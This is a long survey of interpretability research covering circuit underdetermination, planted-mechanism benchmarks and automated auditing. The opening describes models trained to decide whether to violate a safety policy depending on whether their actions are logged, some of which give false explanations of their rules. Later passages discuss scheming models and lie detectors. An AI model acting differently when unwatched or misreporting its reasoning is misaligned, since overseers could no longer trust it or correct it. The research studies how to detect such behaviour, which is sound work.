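The researchers trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy after reading ten facts, such as whether anyone is logging its actions and how risky the request is. Its decision depends on one to four of these facts. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and a third did not learn to explain it.

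An automated investigator, built from two other language models, saw ten of a model's decisions and the facts behind them. It could also see the output of one tool. It then had to predict the model's decisions in 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage it got right:

| What the investigator saw | No explanation learned | True explanation learned | False explanation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
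| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, and relevance patching is a more refined method of the same kind. Each percentage has a margin of error of about two points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

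When models gave truthful explanations, asking them worked at least as well as any of the internal tools. When they gave no explanation or a false one, relevance patching scored about four or five points higher than using the ten decisions alone. Autoencoder features and circuit tracing did not reliably help in any of the three groups.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. The improvement in the best achievable accuracy is at most

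√(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where Y is the model's decision in a new case and W is the tool's output. I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information that W adds about Y for someone who already has the example decisions D, the model's explanation V and the facts of the new case X. If V already states the rule in full, W adds nothing, and the limit is zero.

A tool could identify exactly the right facts and still be useless to an investigator who had already learned them from the model's output. The usefulness of a functional claim, unlike its truth, therefore depends on what else people know. This is awkward for anyone who wants to replace truth with usefulness.

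To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each one gave to the facts in a scenario about buying a car. With relevance patching, about 56 per cent of the variation in the scores depended on whether a fact was part of the rule. With the autoencoder features and another method for reading activations, the figure was never above 2.3 per cent, and for some of these tools much of the variation depended on which fact was being scored. They could detect that the car's colour was in the input, for example, but not whether the model used it.

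The rules were artificial, the models were small, and the investigator couldn't choose its questions. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve harder, more realistic problems. This seems right about the general difficulty of auditing, but less so about sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders they used existed before the models learned their rules, so they may have had no features for what the training added.

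### Will it work on the next model?

A few days after Google DeepMind published its post, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of understanding networks completely, which DeepMind had abandoned. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two reasons for pursuing it.

Different hypotheses can predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that is scheming can act just like one that isn't. Gao compares testing a model from outside to looking for a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little, and the overall picture may be misleading. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, may notice many wrong assumptions at once.

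The second is that future AI systems will probably be very different from present ones. A method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. If we know why it works, we have a better idea of which changes would break it.

The "living room" feature supports this second argument up to a point. Anyone who knew it responded only to the English phrase could have predicted that it would fail on French. But when Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight tasks on altered data, ordinary logistic regression often did better than the autoencoder probes, although nobody had worked out what the regression was responding to. So a tool we don't understand may fail less often than one we do, even though understanding a tool helps us predict when it will fail.

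Researchers who judge by use can also test a tool in unfamiliar conditions, as Smith and colleagues did with the jailbreaks they held out. Their results are a good reason to expect the probe to work on other jailbreaks of roughly the same kinds, but a much weaker reason to expect it to work on a future model, since they could not test it on one.

Google DeepMind warns that a method can also succeed on a proxy task and fail at the real goal. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a test and miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep asking how their task might mislead them. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the pragmatic approach but objects that the team doesn't say how anyone would notice that a task had misled them. Without real cases of strategic deception to test the detector on, a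 researcher would have to rely on some account of what it responds to, which is again a functional claim.

Gao also argues that ambitious research can measure its progress. To test a feature's label, researchers can use it to predict when the feature will be active. They then substitute the predictions for the real activations and measure how much worse the model performs. They can test circuits with causal scrubbing. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures available, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

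Gao's own group has explained behaviours about as complex as GPT-2 small's choice of a name with only half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for that choice has 26 heads with 64 channels each. But Gao's group trained new models to be easier to interpret, so the result doesn't show that existing models have equally simple explanations. Gao acknowledges this difference and guesses that researchers will be able to extend the technique.

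One reader replied to Gao that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems learn so much detail about the world. The reader argued that being sure of even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might invalidate it. If Gao would accept answers that are more reliable but not certain, the reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

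Another objection is that nobody can foresee which discoveries will be useful. A reader of Google DeepMind's post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of induction heads, whose discovery led to better designs for some language models. Google DeepMind's team concedes that it may miss some breakthroughs by preferring short, time-limited exploration. But this disagreement is about which hypotheses to pursue rather than which to accept.

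The two sides disagree less about what evidence is needed to accept a hypothesis. Google DeepMind counts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, provided that researchers can state the result without interpretability jargon. Its example is the claim that a single direction in a language model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. If so, removing the direction should make the model comply. That result is enough for an engineer who only wants to change how often the model refuses. But the same prediction would come true if the direction represented danger and the model refused whatever it represented as dangerous. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to use the direction to check, for example, whether a model recognised that a request was dangerous before complying with it.

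## Does the evidence single out one explanation?

To choose between the two accounts of the refusal direction (that it controls refusal or that it represents danger), researchers need evidence that fits one account better than the other. The five positions differ on how often such evidence exists. People who rely on interventions tend to expect that a better experiment will provide it. Those who compare explanations expect that the evidence will often fit rival accounts equally well, and they then choose by virtues such as simplicity. Those who judge by use doubt that such ties matter.

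### More data or different data

If two people always stand on a scale together, weighing them repeatedly will give their combined weight more and more precisely, but it will never show what either of them weighs. In statistical terms, only the combined weight is identifiable from these data. Weighing one person alone would be enough to work out both weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations of networks. A researcher chooses a set of candidate explanations, a set of questions about the network and a measure of error. One question might be what the network outputs for a given sentence, and another might be what it would output if someone set a unit to zero. The error of a candidate e is

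L(e) = average over all questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has declared unimportant in advance.

L is an average over all the questions, including those nobody has asked yet. A researcher with only a few examples may choose the wrong candidate by chance, and more examples will correct the mistake. But if two candidates have the same L, more examples of the same kind will never distinguish them.

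The paper's example is a tiny network that copies its input, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The candidate explanations are circuits, and testing a circuit means holding every unit outside it at zero.

| Circuit | Predicts ordinary outputs | Predicts the effect of setting A to 1 | Predicts the effect of setting B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
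| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| B alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

A alone, B alone, and A and B together all predict the network's ordinary outputs perfectly, so running it more times would not distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help either, because A alone and B alone are equally small and play identical roles. That preference would also exclude A and B together, the only circuit that predicts everything. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out B alone, because B alone predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone in the same way.

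As long as one candidate explanation is correct on every question, more questions can only reduce the number that remain, which is a good reason to intervene. But the right interventions were easy to choose here because we could see both paths. In a large network, a backup path might operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will expose it.

Ties also arise when the candidate explanations are so flexible that many of them fit the evidence. According to the paper, this is the main problem for probes and sparse autoencoders. The usual remedy is to restrict the candidates rather than run more experiments.

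### Every explanation of a very small network

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a language model, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

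Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks for "1 then 0" and for "0 then 1", and outputs 1 if it finds either.

The group first started from the network, running every possible circuit on its own and keeping those that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit they kept, they listed every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates that was consistent from one layer to the next. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

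We can interpret a neuron in more than one way because its activity can take more than two values. Suppose the activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any activity above 0.3 as "on", but AND if we count only activity above 0.7.

The group also started from two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for sets of neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 different placements altogether.

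The 45,543 explanations are less worrying than they look, because the circuits were only tested for whether they work alone. The network with two paths shows that a circuit can pass this test and fail the next intervention. Some of the readings may also be compatible, since the neuron in my example carries information about both OR and AND. The 159 placements are stronger evidence of a problem, because they passed the kind of swapping test that many researchers treat as proof. But Méloux and colleagues point out that this test doesn't require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. A stricter test might eliminate some of the 159.

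The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. But training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but have far more to learn, so we can't tell from these trends how many explanations they would have.

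The group also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines this question in pretrained language models from three families, testing every subset of the groups of neurons that a researcher would report as responsible for an answer. Alternative subsets that were also sufficient were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Ties therefore occur in real models, but their number varies, and researchers can measure it for a particular group of neurons.

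### How to align any network with any algorithm

The rotations in distributed alignment search are linear maps, but the theory behind the method would allow much more flexible ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on flexibility, a network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for the task it performs. The proof makes five assumptions:

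- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The network that adds three numbers shows why the theorem holds. Every input produces its own pattern of activations, so a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. Suppose our hypothesis is that the network starts by adding the first two numbers. The map can translate the activations on [1, 3, 5] into a code that contains the sum of the first two numbers (4) and a record of the whole input. For [4, 5, 6], the sum in the code is 9.

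Swapping the 9 into the code for [1, 3, 5] gives a mixed code that no ordinary input produces. The map must translate this code back into activations, but the network doesn't determine which ones. We can therefore choose activations that make the network output 14, as the hypothesis predicts.

The same method works for the rival hypothesis that the network adds the last two numbers first. The swap should then give 1 + 11 = 12, so we choose activations that produce 12. Both hypotheses get a perfect score because the lookup table does the addition, so the test has zero severity in Mayo's terms.

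A rotation applies the same weights to every input, so it can't assign a separate result to each mixed code. If a rotation correctly predicts thousands of swaps on new inputs, the network itself probably accounts for part of that success. The value of the evidence therefore depends on both the swaps and the restriction to linear maps.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues also used flexible maps to perfectly align an algorithm for choosing the right name with Pythia models that had random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these models because they can't perform the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose during training much as the model's performance did.

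The flexible maps did badly on names that had not appeared in their training data. Testing a map on new names is therefore an easy way to detect memorisation. The poor results also show that researchers may be unable to learn a map that generalises, even when a perfect map exists.

The restriction to linear maps still needs justification, because a linear search may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable this way, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store information non-linearly. A confirmed case in a language model would show that the usual restriction is sometimes too strict.

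The restriction to linear maps may also be too loose. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some linear maps link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable in the hypothesis. The test is worthless without some restriction, but allowing only linear maps doesn't guarantee a correct result.

### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Mahale measures how often two competent researchers would reach different conclusions if they analysed the same model with different but reasonable settings. Part of the motive is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how the systems work. A circuit is poor documentation if a second analyst would have reported a different one.

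Mahale studied how GPT-2 small chooses the right name and set the analysis plan in advance. The study varied seven choices, such as how to ablate a connection and how to score a circuit, using only options from published implementations. One search method failed to run, which left 15,840 combinations of options. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a claim about its size and about whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Only 7,561 combinations produced a claim, because in the rest, no circuit met the required score.

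| Analyses compared | Pairs whose claims differ |
|---|---|
| All that produced a claim | 73.2% |
| Those with the same scoring metric | 59.4% |
| Those with circuits of the same size, comparing layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, comparing layers only | 38.2% |

There were nine different claims, so the first figure could not have been much above 89 per cent. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, but some remains when the circuits are the same size and the claim leaves size out. Circuits found by analysis still agree more often than random ones of the same size. When the claim covers both size and layers, discovered circuits of equal size disagree 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for random ones.

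Mahale also proposes a criterion for filing a claim with a regulator. At a tolerance of α, the most common claim must account for at least 1 − α of the analyses. The evidence failed even at a tolerance of 0.2, where the most common claim needed to account for at least 80 per cent of the analyses but accounted for only 41.1 per cent.

Regulators could apply this criterion without deciding which settings are correct, but agreement does not guarantee accuracy. All the circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same claim, but random circuits of that size also agreed with one another. Someone who considered only large circuits could therefore meet the criterion with a claim that is almost uninformative about the model. Requiring the claim to do better than random circuits would help prevent this.

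The figure of 73.2 per cent doesn't measure how many equally good explanations there are. About a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small were right on only about 51 per cent of examples, so they are too inaccurate to be serious rivals to a good explanation. Different ways of ablating a connection also test different things about the network, so their results need not match.

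The study covers one model and one task. One scoring metric accounts for 52 per cent of the surviving analyses, instead of the 25 per cent expected from the design. Mahale has preregistered a replication on a Pythia model but has not yet run it. Even so, the results are a good reason to distrust claims about a circuit's location that rest on a single choice of settings.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows that comparing two circuits involves similar choices. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then compared an ordinary network with one trained with 75 per cent of its weights held at zero. The two networks seemed to share many of their most important attention heads, but some heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule had decided which of them to include. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties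 at random, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between groups of connections was low anyway, and sometimes close to chance.

Some of their other findings were more robust. Certain components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules, but not in the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these components in a sparse network made it worse at the combined proofs but had little effect on the simple ones. This supports a claim about the group even if some of its members were included by chance.

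### What can we accept when explanations tie?

Several explanations can be true at once if they answer different questions or describe different levels. Lagrange's and Hamilton's equations, for example, describe the same motion and make the same predictions. Similarly, some circuit explanations that fit the evidence equally well are compatible. In the network with two paths, "A is enough" and "B is enough" are both true. They conflict only if someone adds that the network uses only one of the paths.

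This reply doesn't cover every case. Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the method of simplification fixed, and counted explanations as incompatible if they specified different algorithms or locations.

The evidence may also single out something larger than a neuron or a direction. Suppose a network represents the orientation of a curve as a point in a plane. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane can describe the point, so there may be no reason to prefer one pair, even if the evidence clearly shows which plane the network uses. A claim about the plane doesn't need a related assumption that Lin and Liu list behind work on sparse autoencoders, that the autoencoder has found the model's true directions and not an arbitrary rotation of them.

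But it does need evidence about location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions may not show where the network represents each variable.

Another possibility is that structurally different circuits carry out the same computation. According to Mahale, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that this can happen. To see whether it explained the disagreement in *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale checked whether the circuits succeeded on the same examples. Their successes overlapped barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.015), which suggests that the circuits were not interchangeable. Many of the circuits performed badly, which makes this test less informative, but kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, which were right about 95 per cent of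 the time.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more direct test, which estimates whether two models have the same interpretation without first finding it. A positive result would support the claim that the algorithm is stable, but it wouldn't show which algorithm it is. That can remain unclear even within a single network, since two algorithms fitted one XOR network perfectly.

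The most cautious policy is to accept only what is common to all the explanations that still fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of these explanations instead of picking one. If we can't tell whether a unit represents "this text is French" or "the next word should be French", we can still accept that it is active on ordinary French prose. This rule is sensible, but it often means accepting a weaker claim than the researcher hoped to make. It is also hard to apply to a large network, because nobody has a complete list of the explanations that fit.

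Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But explanations that agree on every case tested so far may make different predictions about the next one. A user who picks one and ignores the alternatives is relying on new cases being similar to the old ones.

### Quine and the alternatives nobody has thought of

Philosophers call the general problem underdetermination. W. V. Quine took Duhem's point further in 1951, arguing that we can hold on to any statement if we change enough of our other beliefs. He also took seriously the possibility that incompatible theories could each fit every possible observation.

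The theorem about flexible maps illustrates Quine's first point. A researcher who adjusts the map can keep any algorithm for the task, whatever the swapping experiments show. Quine thought scientists decide what to revise partly by seeking simplicity and partly by trying to disturb as few of their beliefs as possible. Choosing linear maps for their simplicity is a similar decision, but researchers can partly test it by trying the maps on random networks and new names.

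The philosopher Kyle Stanford was more worried about theories that nobody has thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory available when their evidence also supported well another theory they had not thought of. Charles Darwin, for example, proposed that parts of the body send particles to the reproductive organs, which pass them to offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material.

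Further evidence can decide between explanations that fit the existing evidence equally well, but only after someone has thought of them. An exhaustive search reduces this problem for XOR, because Méloux and colleagues could list all 56 formulas of the kind they allowed, though these were only combinations of simple logic gates. Nobody knows how to write such a list for a language model.

Unlike Darwin, interpretability researchers can run almost any intervention they think of. If two explanations imply different effects for an intervention on a particular input, running the experiment will show that at least one of them is wrong. It is harder to settle what a component represents, because two labels may imply the same result for every intervention anyone has proposed.

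Researchers could find out how serious the problem is for a large model by taking one well-studied behaviour and searching for explanations that pass the same tests but differ as much as possible. They would then apply new interventions and new kinds of input, chosen before they saw which explanations had survived. If only one explanation remained as the tests became more varied, the earlier ties would have been due to a lack of suitable experiments. If very different explanations kept passing, there would be much less reason to expect a unique answer for that behaviour. If researchers proved that two of them must agree under every possible intervention, no further experiment on the network could decide between them.

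## Can networks with known mechanisms calibrate the tests?

When researchers build a network around a chosen algorithm, they know the correct explanation of it, so they can score a method by whether it finds that explanation. They disagree about how much a good score shows about other networks, because a method that recovers a built-in mechanism may still fail on mechanisms that came from ordinary training.

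### Building a network around the answer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Operations on each token separately become MLP layers, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads.

One program that Tracr compiles into a network computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "xacx", the first step marks the tokens 1, 0, 0, 1. The second step averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. To compile the program, Tracr determines which values each variable can take, builds a block of weights for each step, assigns the blocks to layers and reserves separate directions in the residual stream for each variable. The resulting residual stream has 14 dimensions, and the network's builder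 knows what each one represents.

Most weights in a compiled network are zero, unlike those in a trained network. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training them to work with fewer dimensions. The fraction program needed only six. A compressed network for sorting numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but even this limited training had made the known mechanism a partly wrong description of how it worked. The network seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, while the compiled version used a separate dimension for each possible position.

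In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train a network from the start to contain a given circuit. They assign each step of the circuit to a component, swap that component's activity between inputs, and penalise the network whenever its output differs from what the circuit would produce. A network could pass every swap while components outside the circuit also affected its output, so they swap the activity of the unassigned components too and penalise any change in the output.

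Gupta and colleagues' collection has 86 small networks. One follows a simplified version of the name circuit from GPT-2 small, and the rest follow Tracr programs. When they replaced components' activity with averages, only the circuit's components affected the output. When they used zeros instead, some components outside the circuit also did. They concede that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate accounts of how the networks work, though many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement.

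### Which methods recover the planted circuit?

Most search methods give every connection in a network an importance score. If researchers planted the circuit themselves, they can calculate the AUROC, which is the chance that a connection inside the circuit scores higher than one outside it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their networks. ACDC patches connections one at a time and drops those that make little difference. It clearly outperformed (p ≈ 0.0004) subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off. Earlier comparisons, based largely on circuits that people had found by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from gradients, did badly, but this may be because of how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. The gradients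 were unusually small, perhaps because the networks had been trained until they followed their planted circuits perfectly.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that tests methods on one planted network and four ordinary language models. The ordinary models have no answer key, so the benchmark measures how closely a circuit C reproduces the full network N:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

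Here m is the strength of the preference for the right answer, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. The benchmark then averages |1 − f| over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is the best possible score. These are some of the results for the task of choosing the right name:

| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance from full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
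| Gradient estimates averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimates with average replacement values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Information flow routes, which involve no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples, or that patching connections one at a time fails to predict the effect of removing several. The method also did poorly on Qwen-2.5, an ordinary model, so the planted circuit isn't obviously the cause. It is also possible that the score used for GPT-2 small rewards the wrong circuits.

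Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested that possibility. They took ten circuits from InterpBench and four that people had found in trained language models, and made altered versions by swapping some parts for others while keeping each circuit the same size. They then checked whether the version that more often matched the full network's answers on new prompts also got the better faithfulness score.

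The score made some mistakes on every task, and many more when it replaced the activity outside the circuit with zeros. On one InterpBench task, the zero-based score rated an altered circuit above the planted one in 71.7 per cent of comparisons between the two. In those cases, the altered circuit matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often than the planted one, on average. Replacing activity with activity from other prompts reduced the error rate to 1.1 per cent. The comparison slightly favours this second method, because Geng and colleagues also used activity from other prompts when they measured which circuit was better, but that is hard to accept as the explanation for a 61-point gap.

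This is a strong case for using planted mechanisms to check the tests, because someone who had only the faithfulness score would have accepted the altered circuit. The finding also seems to carry over to trained models. When Geng and colleagues compared altered circuits with one another, replacing activity with zeros caused more errors than replacing it with activity from other prompts on all fourteen tasks, including the four from ordinary language models.

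Researchers don't always check new methods on networks with known mechanisms. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the MIB benchmark. Several entries improved on earlier faithfulness results, but the results table has no score for any of them on the planted circuit.

For sparse autoencoders, researchers plant features in artificial activations instead of planting circuits in networks. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added a few together for each example. TopK, the autoencoder design that did best, recovered nearly all the directions in one version of the data, but in another version every design found only the most frequent features. The ranking of methods may therefore depend on how common the planted features are, and nobody knows how common features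 are in a language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses planted features to test the benchmarks themselves. It includes deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one built from the right answers, and a sound benchmark should rank the perfect one first.

### Three games on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) describes a similar test on a device that nobody had built for the purpose. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

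They disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest mattered to only one game, so a researcher might have wrongly concluded that certain transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that are useful in many programs.

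The other methods also found real patterns. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, and the chip's clock signals showed up in a statistical summary of its overall activity. None of the methods revealed how the chip is organised into registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and circuits that decode instructions. Jonas and Kording could tell that these were poor explanations only because they already knew how the chip works.

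"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" acknowledges that brains differ from microprocessors, so a method that fails on the chip might do better on a brain. Its warning about labels still applies to language models. If researchers test an attention head only on sentences about Mary and John, they may name it for its role in those sentences when it does something much more general.

### Published explanations as the answer key

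Large language models have no planted circuit for most behaviours, so some researchers use published explanations instead. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a program to search for circuits, measures "ground-truth recovery" by how much of a published circuit the program finds. It argues that because people found those circuits without using the program's reward, finding them again shows that the program has captured the real mechanism. But those people, like the program, relied on patching and ablation.

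*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six search methods on GPT-2 small's choice of a name and compared the most important heads with those in the published circuit. One method's circuit kept all of the model's performance when everything else was set to zero, yet it shared no top heads with the published one. Another method found two-thirds of the published heads, but its circuit kept only about 22 per cent of the performance. The published circuit may be one of several that work, or the score based on zeros may be misleading, as it often was for Geng and colleagues.

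*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines the use of written explanations as an answer key. It presents an automated researcher built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The system designed experiments on the components of six published circuits and described what each component did. A second language model judged whether the descriptions matched those in the original papers. The system seemed competitive with human researchers, but three problems made this result hard to interpret.

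Some of the published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in a Pythia model a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary passages it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. An automated researcher that correctly rejected the label would have lost marks.

Claude could also recite the name circuit from memory, including the individual head numbers. To test whether it was relying on that memory, the researchers mixed random noise into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than about 70 per cent of the results, so it was not just repeating what it remembered. Its accuracy hardly changed at lower levels of noise, which could mean either that it had used its memory or that it could still detect the pattern.

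A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well as the one that designed its own experiments. A score based only on final answers doesn't reward testing a hypothesis on new cases.

One proposed alternative doesn't require knowing the network's mechanism in advance. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's behaviour mostly unchanged. By this measure, the groups of heads that people had identified were more coherent than random groups on all five tasks tested. That supports the groupings, but two heads can be interchangeable even if people are wrong about what they do.

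### Would success carry over?

The changes that make a network's mechanism known also make the network easier to understand, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that calibration would carry over to ordinary trained networks. Compiled networks give each variable its own directions, whereas trained networks often appear to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover programs directly from compiled weights. It reproduced over 30 per cent of them exactly, and more than 70 per cent of its programs did the same thing as the originals. But the model was trained on compiled weights, whose simple form makes them readable, so these results give very little reason to expect it to work on GPT-2.

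Another difference is that Gupta and colleagues' training discourages backups like those in GPT-2 small, because it penalises a network whenever a swap in the circuit fails to have its predicted effect. A method could therefore do well on InterpBench and still give wrong results on networks that self-repair.

The networks are also tiny, and each performs one task. Gupta and colleagues accept that their results may not represent larger models, but argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on the most advanced models. Lindner and colleagues similarly call compiled networks a minimum bar. This reasoning usually holds, but planting a mechanism can create difficulties, as the small gradients did, so a failure counts against a method only after someone has checked that planting the mechanism didn't cause it.

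More direct evidence comes from models with planted behaviours, like those in auditing games. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) used seven methods to train 61 small language models to show unwanted or unnatural behaviours. The training method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could identify a behaviour, and much of the variation remained after allowing for how strongly each model showed it. Models were often harder to interpret when the behaviour was mixed into a more realistic stage of training than when it was added afterwards, as is standard. A tool's success on models made the standard way may therefore overstate what it can do.

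One response is to build more realistic networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) releases 35 models trained on natural language, with known computational units in every layer. These should help researchers test whether a method finds the right units, though researchers can know where the units are without knowing what each one represents.

### How to check the first thermometer

Other sciences have had to trust instruments before they had anything to check them against, as the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes for thermometers in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer is accurate if mercury expands evenly with temperature, but we can't check whether it does without already knowing the temperature. Comparing mercury with another liquid doesn't show which one expands evenly. If we mark mercury and alcohol thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and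 divide each scale into 100 equal degrees, alcohol reads about 44 when mercury reads 50.

Investigators first used sensations of hot and cold to check that early instruments were roughly right. They then used the instruments to correct the sensations, for example when the same lukewarm water felt warm to one hand and cool to the other. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

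Even the fixed points used to calibrate thermometers needed correction. Water boils at slightly different temperatures in different vessels, so investigators switched to the steam above it, whose temperature varied less. In the 1840s Victor Regnault added a test that didn't require knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. This didn't prove that air thermometers were accurate, but it was a good reason to reject mercury ones for precise work.

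Planted mechanisms could serve as fixed points for interpretability. Geng and colleagues used them to find faults in a score that researchers had trusted, which is a small example of iteration. But the fixed points are not yet steady, because a tool's results depend on how someone planted the behaviour. Disagreement among reasonable circuit analyses of GPT-2 small suggests that many methods would also fail Regnault's test. And while a thermometer that is right at freezing and boiling is probably not far wrong in between, we can't make the same inference from two planted circuits to GPT-2 small, because no scale places it between them.

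### Do the instruments share their mistakes?

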